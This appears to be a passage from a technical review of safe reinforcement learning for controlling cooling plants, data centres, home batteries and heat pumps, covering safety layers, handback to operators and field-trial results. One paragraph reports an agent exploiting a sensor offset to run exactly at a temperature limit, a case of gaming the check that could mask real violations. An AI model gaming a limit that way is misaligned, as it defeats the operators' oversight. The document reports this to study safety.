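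The trials took place between the cooler and warmer seasons. Savings were smaller when it was hot and demand was high, because the machines were already near full capacity, which left the agent few choices. A plant running near full capacity also has little spare cooling to correct a mistake, so a summer heatwave would have been a harder test of safety.

### Handing back control

The ordinary controller ran each building by default, and the agent could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. The agent lost control automatically if it broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. Either side could also switch the agent off by hand. The building's own management system checked every action and could change it before passing it on.

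At times the limits contradicted one another and left the agent with no allowed action. This is the deadlock described earlier for safety layers, and here the handback resolved it. The limits conflicted because building managers had never had to write them down so precisely. The managers could easily judge whether a given situation was acceptable, but they found it much harder to list every limit in advance. The team had to compare the agent's decisions with the ordinary controller's to discover that some limits forbade actions the ordinary controller took routinely.

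The agent also learned to work around a faulty sensor. The temperature sensor inside one chiller read about 1 degree higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit applied. The agent therefore set the chiller about 1 degree above the limit, which brought the main pipe exactly to the limit and saved energy without breaking it. But if the main sensor had been the faulty one and read too low, the same behaviour would have made the water too warm without any recorded violation.

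### Correcting actions with a heat balance

Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore studied what happens without such filters. In *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control* (2022), they argue that an agent that learns limits from penalties must experience enough unsafe states to learn to avoid them. They tested this on a simulated data hall where the temperature had to stay at or below 32 degrees. The agent set the temperature and flow of the supply air every 15 minutes.

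Over 50 simulated days, or 4,800 decisions, agents trained with penalties broke the limit more than 1,000 times in the worst case. Lowering the target to 21 degrees did not solve the problem, as the temperature still sometimes exceeded the limit by more than 15 degrees.

Their alternative, Safari, first trains the agent to imitate an ordinary controller, using records from safe operation. This prevented violations for three days, but they began on the fourth, when the agent started to look for better actions. Safari therefore also corrects unsafe actions, using a heat balance to predict the temperature of the hall. In its simplest form,

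T = T_supply + kP/f,

where P is the heat from the servers, f the flow of supply air and k a constant that can be estimated from past records. With P in kilowatts and f in kilograms per second, k is close to 1.

Suppose the servers give off 100 kW and the agent proposes supplying 8 kg of air per second at 21 degrees. The predicted temperature is 21 + 100/8 = 33.5 degrees, which is too hot. Safari looks for the smallest change that lowers it to 32 degrees, which is to supply about 8.7 kg per second at 20.5 degrees.

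The physics matters because the records contain only safe states. Wang and colleagues also trained a neural network to predict the temperature, but it did well only when its training data included random actions that led to unsafe states. Operators want to avoid collecting such data. The heat balance has the same form in safe and unsafe states. A version of it that tracks temperature changes over time, fitted only on safe records, predicted the temperature with an average error below 0.9 degrees, even in tests that included unsafe states.

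With that version, called Safari-2, the agent broke the limit five times in 50 days, about 1 percent as often as the penalty-trained agent in the same test. A controller that stepped in only after a violation and one that corrected actions with a linear model each had hundreds of violations.

These tests used a simple daily pattern of server load. The team then used load data from a real data centre with 4,000 servers, where the load can change between decisions. Safari-3 handles this by assuming that the load will rise as fast as it ever has in the records:

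| Controller | Violations | Excess in a typical (median) violation | Average power of the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | not reported | not reported | 110.7 kW |
| Penalty-trained agent | 3,446 | 4.46 °C | 79.5 kW |
| Safari-2 | 42 | 0.65 °C | 81.3 kW |
| Safari-3 | 18 | 0.34 °C | 82.2 kW |

Avoiding more than 99 percent of the violations raised power use by only about 3 percent compared with the penalty-trained agent. But 18 violations remained, and Wang and colleagues say that guaranteeing none would be difficult because the heat load is uncertain. As a final safeguard outside the agent, they suggest a standby cooling unit that blows cold air directly into the hot zone when frequent measurements show that the zone is near the limit.

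The power savings are less certain than the reduction in violations. In an earlier test without the correction, the agent cut the servers' own power use by more than 20 percent, because cooler air let their internal fans slow down. A real data centre would save as much only if its server fans behaved like the simulated ones. A longer version of the work, *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022), extended the method to halls where some spots are hotter than others, and the saving there was 14 percent compared with PID control.

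The live trials do not contradict the argument about penalties, since neither relied on penalties alone to make exploration safe.

### Why slow heat helps

Exploration is more tolerable on a cooling plant than on a power network partly because water and buildings warm slowly. Suppose a plant holds 100 cubic metres of chilled water and removes 700 kW of heat. If an exploratory action reduces cooling by 10 percent, the water warms by about 0.05 degrees before the next decision five minutes later. Even with no cooling, it would warm by only half a degree. The controller can measure the effect of a poor choice and reverse it well before the water becomes too warm. The slow response also leaves time for checking. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* notes that buildings allow several minutes between actions, enough for a lengthy search for good settings.

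A power network leaves much less time to act. In the frequency study, a rotor angle could cross its limit before any action took effect. An overload can also spread, whereas slightly warm cooling water affects only the buildings it serves, usually by making them uncomfortable.

However, the air around servers heats up much faster than water. By the heat balance, a hall with 600 kg of air, 100 kW of heat and 10 kg of supply air per second at 20 degrees settles at 30 degrees. If the agent halves the airflow, the temperature rises past 32 degrees within 30 seconds and reaches 39 within five minutes, although the metal in the racks would slow this somewhat. At that speed, one bad decision in a 15-minute interval is enough to overheat the hall, which may be why the simulated violations were so large.

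Lazic and colleagues avoided this by limiting each change and measuring every 30 seconds. If the airflow could fall by no more than 0.2 kg per second at a time, the first step would raise the temperature by at most 0.2 degrees. The margin for exploration therefore depends on how much an action can change the temperature before the next measurement, which the designer can influence.

Slow responses also make mistakes harder to detect. Luo and colleagues did not allow chillers to switch on and off more than once every two hours. Suppose the agent turns one off in the plant with 100 cubic metres of water, and the remaining chillers fall 100 kW short. After 15 minutes, the water has warmed by only 0.2 degrees, so the action may well pass a check that looks only 15 minutes ahead. If the chiller has to stay off for two hours, the water warms by 1.7 degrees. The team therefore used fixed rules,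 rather than the learning agent, to choose the number of chillers.

### From trials to routine use

Some recent projects avoid exploration on live equipment altogether. Meta trains its agent in a simulator because, according to its *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), online RL could breach service requirements or overheat equipment. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhan, Zhu and colleagues used offline training for a data centre in commercial operation. In 2,000 hours of live experiments, their method saved 14 to 21 percent of cooling energy without violating any safety or operational limit. This is the strongest reported safety record among the live cooling trials described here, but 2,000 hours is only about 83 days. By the calculation used earlier for a test year, 83 independent days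 without a violation are compatible with violations on about 13 days a year.

Deployment remains limited. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, write in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* that RL in production-scale data centres is still in its early stages. They cite surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76 percent in 2022 to 58 percent in 2024, largely because operators worried about new points of failure and opaque decisions. They obtained their own saving of 4.09 percent on a digital twin of a real data centre. A September 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, also finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

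*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, the November 2026 review, cites a survey in which only seven studies, or 14 percent, reported more than 12 months of continuous operation in a real building, and none exceeded 24 months. According to the review, reported savings of 25 to 50 percent may be too optimistic if controllers drift, equipment wears out or people use the building differently over time. A trial of a few months would miss many of these changes.

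Besides the lack of hard guarantees, another obstacle is fitting a learning agent into an existing control system. Many of the controllers below the agent already retune themselves, for instance when an air handler switches from heating to cooling, so the plant's response to the same command can change. The review therefore recommends that designers specify how much authority the agent has, which fallback applies and when to transfer control. It describes a gradual route, similar to the one Google took, in which the software first only monitors the plant, then suggests settings, and finally sends them to the building's existing controllers.

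Each new building also requires repeating much of the work. According to the review, an objective tuned for one building cannot simply be transferred to another, and few operators have the accurate building data or skilled staff needed to maintain a digital twin. Luo and colleagues used the same core algorithm at both sites, but found that no off-the-shelf method worked without major changes. They say the engineering and modelling effort each new site requires is a barrier to wider use.

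## Four test houses: training online on real batteries

In most of the cooling trials, heat built up slowly or operators tolerated small violations. There is less leeway with a house's main breaker, which cuts off the whole house if the current stays too high for too long. In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues trained RL agents on home batteries behind such a breaker, using a safety layer that they had previously tested only in simulation.

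### The houses and the rotation

The four "houses" are electrical installations in a laboratory in Zellik, Belgium, and nobody lives in them. Each has a real battery, real solar panels, a grid connection and an official meter. Electric heaters stand in for the household's appliances and an electric car, following recordings of a real home and a real driver. All four houses had the same consumption and the same car, but their equipment differed:

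| House | Battery | Maximum charging / discharging power | Solar panels | Main breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 kWh | 3.2 / 3.2 kW | 3.4 kW | 9.2 kVA |
| 2 | 5.0 kWh | 2.5 / 2.5 kW | 5.6 kW | 17.2 kVA |
| 3 | 15.3 kWh | 3.0 / 4.0 kW | 3.0 kW | 9.2 kVA |
| 4 | 3.6 kWh | 1.7 / 2.5 kW | 2.6 kW | 9.2 kVA |

The limit that mattered was 9.2 kW through the grid connection, which is easy to exceed. The car can charge at 7.4 kW, so if the battery in house 1 charges at full power at the same time, the two draw 10.6 kW, not counting the house's other loads.

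The team compared RL with fixed rules, a decision tree and model predictive control. Every day at 15:00, each controller moved to a different house, so none benefited from a better battery or larger panels. There are 24 ways to assign four controllers to four houses, and the team ran each one twice, for a total of 48 days, so each controller spent 12 days in each house. For a fair start, the software made sure every battery was full by 15:00, charging it at full power if necessary. This deadline, which an ordinary home doesn't have, caused some of the violations described below.

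The experiment ran from 11 April to 17 June 2024, and 19 of its 67 days were unusable. An undersized breaker on the heater circuit of house 2 caused six of these, and batteries that stopped responding caused five. A server restart and a software error together caused four, a faulty grid meter caused two, and a blown main breaker in house 3 caused the other two.

### Four controllers

The fixed rules are those found in many home devices. The battery stores surplus solar power and discharges to cover demand, which is called self-consumption. The car charges at full power as soon as someone plugs it in. The decision tree reaches a set-point through a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the price is close to the day's lowest. A search program tried a million candidate trees in a simulation and kept the best. The model predictive controller forecast demand, solar output and the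 car's departure, and recalculated its plan every 15 minutes.

Each house had its own RL agent, which used TD3, the same algorithm as at the simulated heat and power site. Every 15 minutes, the agent received the household demand, the solar output, the charge of the battery and the car, the price, the hour and the day of the week. It then set the power of the battery and the car charger. Its reward was the negative of the energy cost, minus 1 euro whenever the safety layer corrected its action. Under RL, energy cost less than 5 cents per step on average, so the penalty for one correction was more than the energy cost of 20 average steps.

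Before the experiment, the agents learned to imitate the fixed rules. The team used solar and consumption data from January to March to calculate how the rules would have run the battery and charger. Ruddick (2026), whose doctoral thesis *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* includes the experiment, explains that this reflects a practical situation in which the owner has records from a rule-based controller but no simulator. The agents reproduced only about half of the variation in the rules' set-points.

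The agents then explored by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 kW for the car charger. They updated their neural networks once an hour. Each agent made only 1,152 decisions on its house, so the experiment covers the beginning of learning.

### A safety layer that acts every five seconds

The safety layer, OptLayerPolicy, combines OptLayer's correction to the nearest allowed action with a fallback rule. It checked the actions of all four controllers every five seconds. At the simulated heat and power site, the layer checked an action only when the agent chose it, every 15 minutes. In a house, a cloud can cut the solar output or someone can turn on an oven between decisions.

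The layer corrects small excesses as OptLayer did. For example, if charging the car and the battery would put the house 1.6 kW over the grid limit, the layer lowers each charging rate by 0.8 kW.

If a proposal is too far from anything allowed, the layer discards it and uses the fallback. The threshold is

½ [ (change in battery power)² + (change in car power)² ] > 1,000,000,

with power apparently in watts. If both devices share the reduction equally, the fallback takes over when the proposal exceeds the grid limit by more than 2 kW. (This is the distance defined in the 2023 paper. The 2024 paper prints a version that adds the two changes before squaring, so opposite changes would cancel out, which is probably a misprint.)

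Suppose the household uses 3 kW, there is no sun, and the agent wants to charge the car at 7.4 kW and the battery at 2 kW. The total would be 3.2 kW over the limit, so the fallback switches the battery to self-consumption and gives the car as much power as the connection allows. In house 1, a charged battery can supply 3.2 kW, so the car can charge at the full 7.4 kW while the house draws only 7.2 kW from the grid. The nearest allowed action would have reduced the car's charging to 5.8 kW and kept charging the battery.

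The reason for the fallback is that a proposal far outside the limits is probably also uneconomical, and moving it just inside the limits does not make it good. Ceusters and colleagues tested this in their 2023 simulation of the heat and power site. With random proposals, OptLayerPolicy earned 92.4 percent of the reward of a trained, unprotected agent, while OptLayer alone earned 86.1 percent. The fallback rule by itself earned 97.2 percent. After ten simulated years of training, the advantage had disappeared: OptLayerPolicy earned 103.2 percent and OptLayer 103.4 percent. A version that also updated its constraint functions from new data reached 104.9 percent. The fallback therefore helps mainly at the start of training, which matters most on real equipment, where the owner pays for the agent's early mistakes.

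### The cost of learning online

| Controller | Electricity cost | Bought from the grid | Sold to the grid | Energy drawn beyond the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL | €216.1 | 991.7 kWh | 458.3 kWh | 593.9 Wh |
| Fixed rules | €171.7 | 595.3 kWh | 91.3 kWh | 408.4 Wh |
| Model predictive control | €172.8 | 694.9 kWh | 190.5 kWh | 295.5 Wh |
| Decision tree | €171.7 | 638.6 kWh | 142.2 kWh | 27.1 Wh |

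RL cost 25.5 percent more than the other controllers, which were within 0.6 percent of one another. It bought about 400 kWh more than the fixed rules did and sold almost all of it back. Every kWh bought carried 11.4 cents in network charges and taxes that selling did not recover. On 400 kWh that comes to about 45 euros, roughly the whole difference in cost.

Part of this came from how the battery was controlled, not from learning. The agent fixed the battery's power for 15 minutes at a time, so if demand changed, the house could both buy and sell electricity within the same quarter-hour. Ruddick and colleagues recalculated the bills as if these purchases and sales cancelled out. The RL bill fell by about 9 euros. The bill for the fixed rules fell by only 0.5 euros, because a battery in self-consumption mode follows demand continuously. They suggest giving the battery a target for grid power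 instead of fixing the battery's power.

The team also estimated the cost of finishing the training. Over its 12 days, the average RL agent cost 10.8 euros more than the other controllers, or 0.90 euros a day. If this gap shrinks steadily to zero after two years, the total is

10.8 + ½ × 0.90 × 718 = 333.9 euros per house.

The two-year figure comes from an earlier simulation of a different system. In the experiment, three of the four agents narrowed their gap to the best possible result by 2.5 to 4.3 cents a day, while the gap for the agent in house 2 widened slightly. At the average rate, a gap of 90 cents would close in about 40 days. But 12 days per house, with large differences between days, are too few to support either figure.

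Ruddick and colleagues argue that even 334 euros could be less than the engineering cost of the alternatives. For example, after a meter failure, the forecasting program in their own model predictive controller received measurements in the wrong order and predicted solar output at midnight, and the controller charged the car too fast. This and two programming mistakes raised the controller's cost in simulation from 157.8 to 165 euros.

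The decision tree for house 3 performed poorly because of distribution shift. It was trained on data from January to March and charged the battery from midnight until 15:00, which may make sense in winter. In spring, this schedule meant the house bought electricity that its panels would soon have supplied for free. In simulation, the ordinary self-consumption rule for that battery would have saved 10.5 euros.

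The training cost may still be hard to recover. Ruddick finds that the savings from advanced energy management in Belgian homes do not yet, on average, cover the cost and effort of installing it. The 334-euro estimate also includes only the electricity bill, not any violations during training.

### Why the energy figures are incomplete

Energy beyond the limit combines the size and duration of the violations. The 593.9 Wh for RL could come from exceeding the limit by about 200 W for three hours or by about 5 kW for seven minutes, which would affect a breaker very differently. The experiment also doesn't show how many violations the layer prevented, because no controller ran without it.

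The figures also leave out the most serious failure, the blown main breaker in house 3. They cover only the 48 usable days, and the days on which the breaker blew were among the 19 discarded. The paper does not say which controller was running the house at the time.

### A limit in the wrong unit

The breaker blew because the layer's constraint function covered only active power. The heaters and their dimmers also drew an unexpectedly large amount of reactive power, which does no useful work but still adds to the current. A breaker responds to the total current, which depends on the apparent power S:

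S = √(P² + Q²),

where P is active power in kW, Q is reactive power in kvar, and S is in kVA. With 3 kvar of reactive power, an active power of 8.7 kW already gives

√(8.7² + 3²) = 9.2 kVA,

the full rating of the breaker. The layer allowed up to 9.2 kW, or 9.7 kVA with the same reactive power. At 230 volts, that is about 42 amperes through a breaker rated at 40. The layer could therefore work exactly as designed and still overload the connection.

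The mistake also affected learning, because the agent received no penalty at 9 kW even though the connection was overloaded. On 21 May, after 40 of the 67 days, the team changed the layer to limit apparent power and lowered the limit in the model predictive controller to 8.7 kW. From then on, the layer applied the correct limit to every action, but the agents still had to learn it from new penalties.

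The energy figures in the table include only active power above 9.2 kW, so they leave out possible breaker overloads between 8.7 and 9.2 kW. On the other hand, the same threshold appears to apply to house 2, whose breaker could carry almost twice as much.

### Batteries that did not follow their manuals

Even with the right unit, the layer needed an estimate of how much power the battery could deliver. Its model assumed that a battery could discharge until it was empty, but batteries 1 and 2 stopped at 5 percent, and the output of battery 1 dropped by 500 W at 10 percent. Battery 4 could discharge below 10 percent, but if it stopped there, for example at 8 percent, it could not discharge again until it had charged to more than 10 percent. Ruddick and colleagues found none of this in the manufacturers' documentation.

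Suppose the household in house 1 uses 3 kW, the car charges at 7.4 kW, and the battery supplies 1.2 kW, so the connection carries exactly 9.2 kW. When the battery reaches 10 percent, its output drops by 500 W and the connection carries 9.7 kW. Five seconds later, the layer runs again, but its formula still predicts 1.2 kW from the battery, so it leaves the car charging at full power. This error explained many of the violations in the experiment, including cases where the layer did not intervene.

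Checking more often does not help if the formula is wrong. A simple feedback controller on the measured grid power could have helped, because it would have slowed the car's charging whatever caused the excess. The laboratory had no such controller between the safety layer and the equipment.

The self-updating constraint functions that Ceusters and colleagues tested in 2023 might have adjusted to the 500 W drop, but only after it happened. A cautious designer could instead assume the battery supplies nothing below 15 percent. This would reduce usable storage in house 1 by about 0.5 kWh.

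### Calibration, timing and solver failures

The remaining violations had smaller causes. The team used one formula to convert heater commands into power, but the heaters differed between houses, stood outdoors and behaved differently when cold. This caused errors of 150 to 200 W. In normal operation, the other errors in the constraint functions were about 10 to 20 W, although battery 3 took 35 to 40 seconds to settle at a new power level. A margin of about 0.2 kW below the limit would have covered most of these errors, but not the 500 W drop.

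Measurements also came from several systems that reported at different times. If a cloud reduces the solar output by 2 kW and the layer still uses the old value, the connection can carry 2 kW too much until the next reading arrives. Over five seconds, this adds less than 3 Wh, but the peak is high. A larger margin could cover it but would slow charging throughout the day.

The layer's solver also failed in about 0.03 percent of its runs, and the team could not determine why. With more than 800,000 runs, that is roughly 250 failures per controller, or about 20 minutes over the 48 days.

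### How much was due to RL

The missing reactive power, the battery model, the timing of measurements and the solver failures would have affected any controller that relied on this layer. The heater calibration problem came from the laboratory setup and would not arise in a home with real appliances. None of these causes was specific to RL, and the fixed rules, which do not learn or explore, still drew 408.4 Wh beyond the limit.

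The RL agents contributed by requesting too much power more often. While exploring, they tried to charge the car and the battery at high power together. Later they learned to empty the battery early in the experimental day, which left them to refill it at full power before 15:00, sometimes while the car was also charging. The fixed rules did the same and triggered the most interventions of all. RL's total was 45 percent higher than theirs, but the published figures do not separate the effect of exploration from that of learned behavior.

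The controllers' different objectives probably mattered too. The Belgian tariff includes a monthly charge of 3.5 euros for each kW of the highest quarter-hour peak. The decision tree and the model predictive controller accounted for this charge, which favored staying well below 9.2 kW. The RL reward left it out and the fixed rules did not use prices at all, and these two controllers had the most energy beyond the limit. The decision tree charged the car slowly, and its only notable correction came during half an hour of unusually high household demand. An RL agent whose reward included the peak charge might have had fewer violations, so the gap between 593.9 and 27.1 Wh does not measure the risk of RL itself.

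Ruddick and colleagues conclude that the layer makes it possible to train an RL agent safely online, "given an accurate constraint function formulation". But the constraint function used the wrong unit for the first 40 days, and it never matched the batteries' undocumented behaviour. The experiment shows that an agent can learn on real batteries behind such a layer at a modest cost, but the layer did not guarantee that the grid connection stayed within its limit.

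### A winter month in an occupied house

A later field trial used a heat pump instead of a battery, in an occupied house in Indiana. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports about a month of testing for each of the two methods in that house. The researchers found only four earlier field trials of RL for home heating or cooling, with 43 test days in total. Thirty of those days came from a Swiss trial published in 2025, in which an agent trained in a simulator cut energy use by 26 to 32 percent without reducing comfort.

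The Indiana agent had no simulator. It first learned to imitate the existing controller from a month of records. Then, while running the heating, it updated its model of the house and its priorities every two hours on the first day and daily after that. It did not explore deliberately, so it avoided the random trials of the Belgian agents.

Even so, the house became too cold at first, and the occupants reported discomfort on the second day. They complained twice more later in the month, although the temperature then matched their stated preference of 18 degrees. Temperature was only a soft constraint for both methods:

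| | Ordinary thermostat control | Model predictive control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved, adjusted for weather | – | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| Energy saved at the same indoor-outdoor temperature difference | – | 11.3% | 8.0% |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Occupants predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

More than half of RL's saving therefore came from a colder house. The differences in savings between RL and model predictive control were not statistically significant. The two tests also took place in different winters.

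The trial also had a version of the Belgian modelling problem. The agent planned the heat pump's power within hard limits, but the thermostat accepted only temperature settings, in half-degree steps. The heat pump's own controller then set the actual power, which sometimes differed considerably from the plan and so could exceed the limits. This caused no reported harm in Indiana, but it could trip a breaker in a house with a tight grid limit.

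Learning from new data did not always improve the model either. By the end of the month, the agent's model implied that sunshine cooled the house. Mulayim and colleagues suspect that lack of exploration was one cause, because the agent's choices gave it too little information about how the house responds. A safety layer that updates its constraint functions from such data could make a similar mistake.

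The main advantage of RL was that it took less engineering work. The team estimates that a new house would take about six working days with RL and nine with model predictive control. If three days of an engineer's time cost more than 334 euros, the saving supports the Belgian team's argument about training costs. However, the Indiana agent used a different algorithm and started with a physical model of the house.

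### Battery limits that depend on forecasts

*A Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Battery Storage Scheduling* (Ghione, Randazzo and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to study an agent that must schedule a battery once an hour, before it knows the actual demand and solar output. The five-second layer largely avoided this difficulty. The battery may charge only from surplus solar power and may discharge no more than the demand that the panels leave uncovered. Suppose the forecast for that uncovered demand is 50 kWh and the agent discharges 50 kWh. If the actual demand is only 40 kWh, the action breaks the limit, even though a check against the forecast would have approved it.

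Their agent combines a shield that blocks unsafe actions with a reward that discourages them. While the battery was in use, the agent had 74 percent fewer violations than model predictive control and 37 percent fewer than a method with only a shield, though some violations remained. Its economic result differed by less than 1 percent. In the test houses, the layer could measure demand every few seconds and correct the battery within the hour, which a schedule fixed in advance does not allow.
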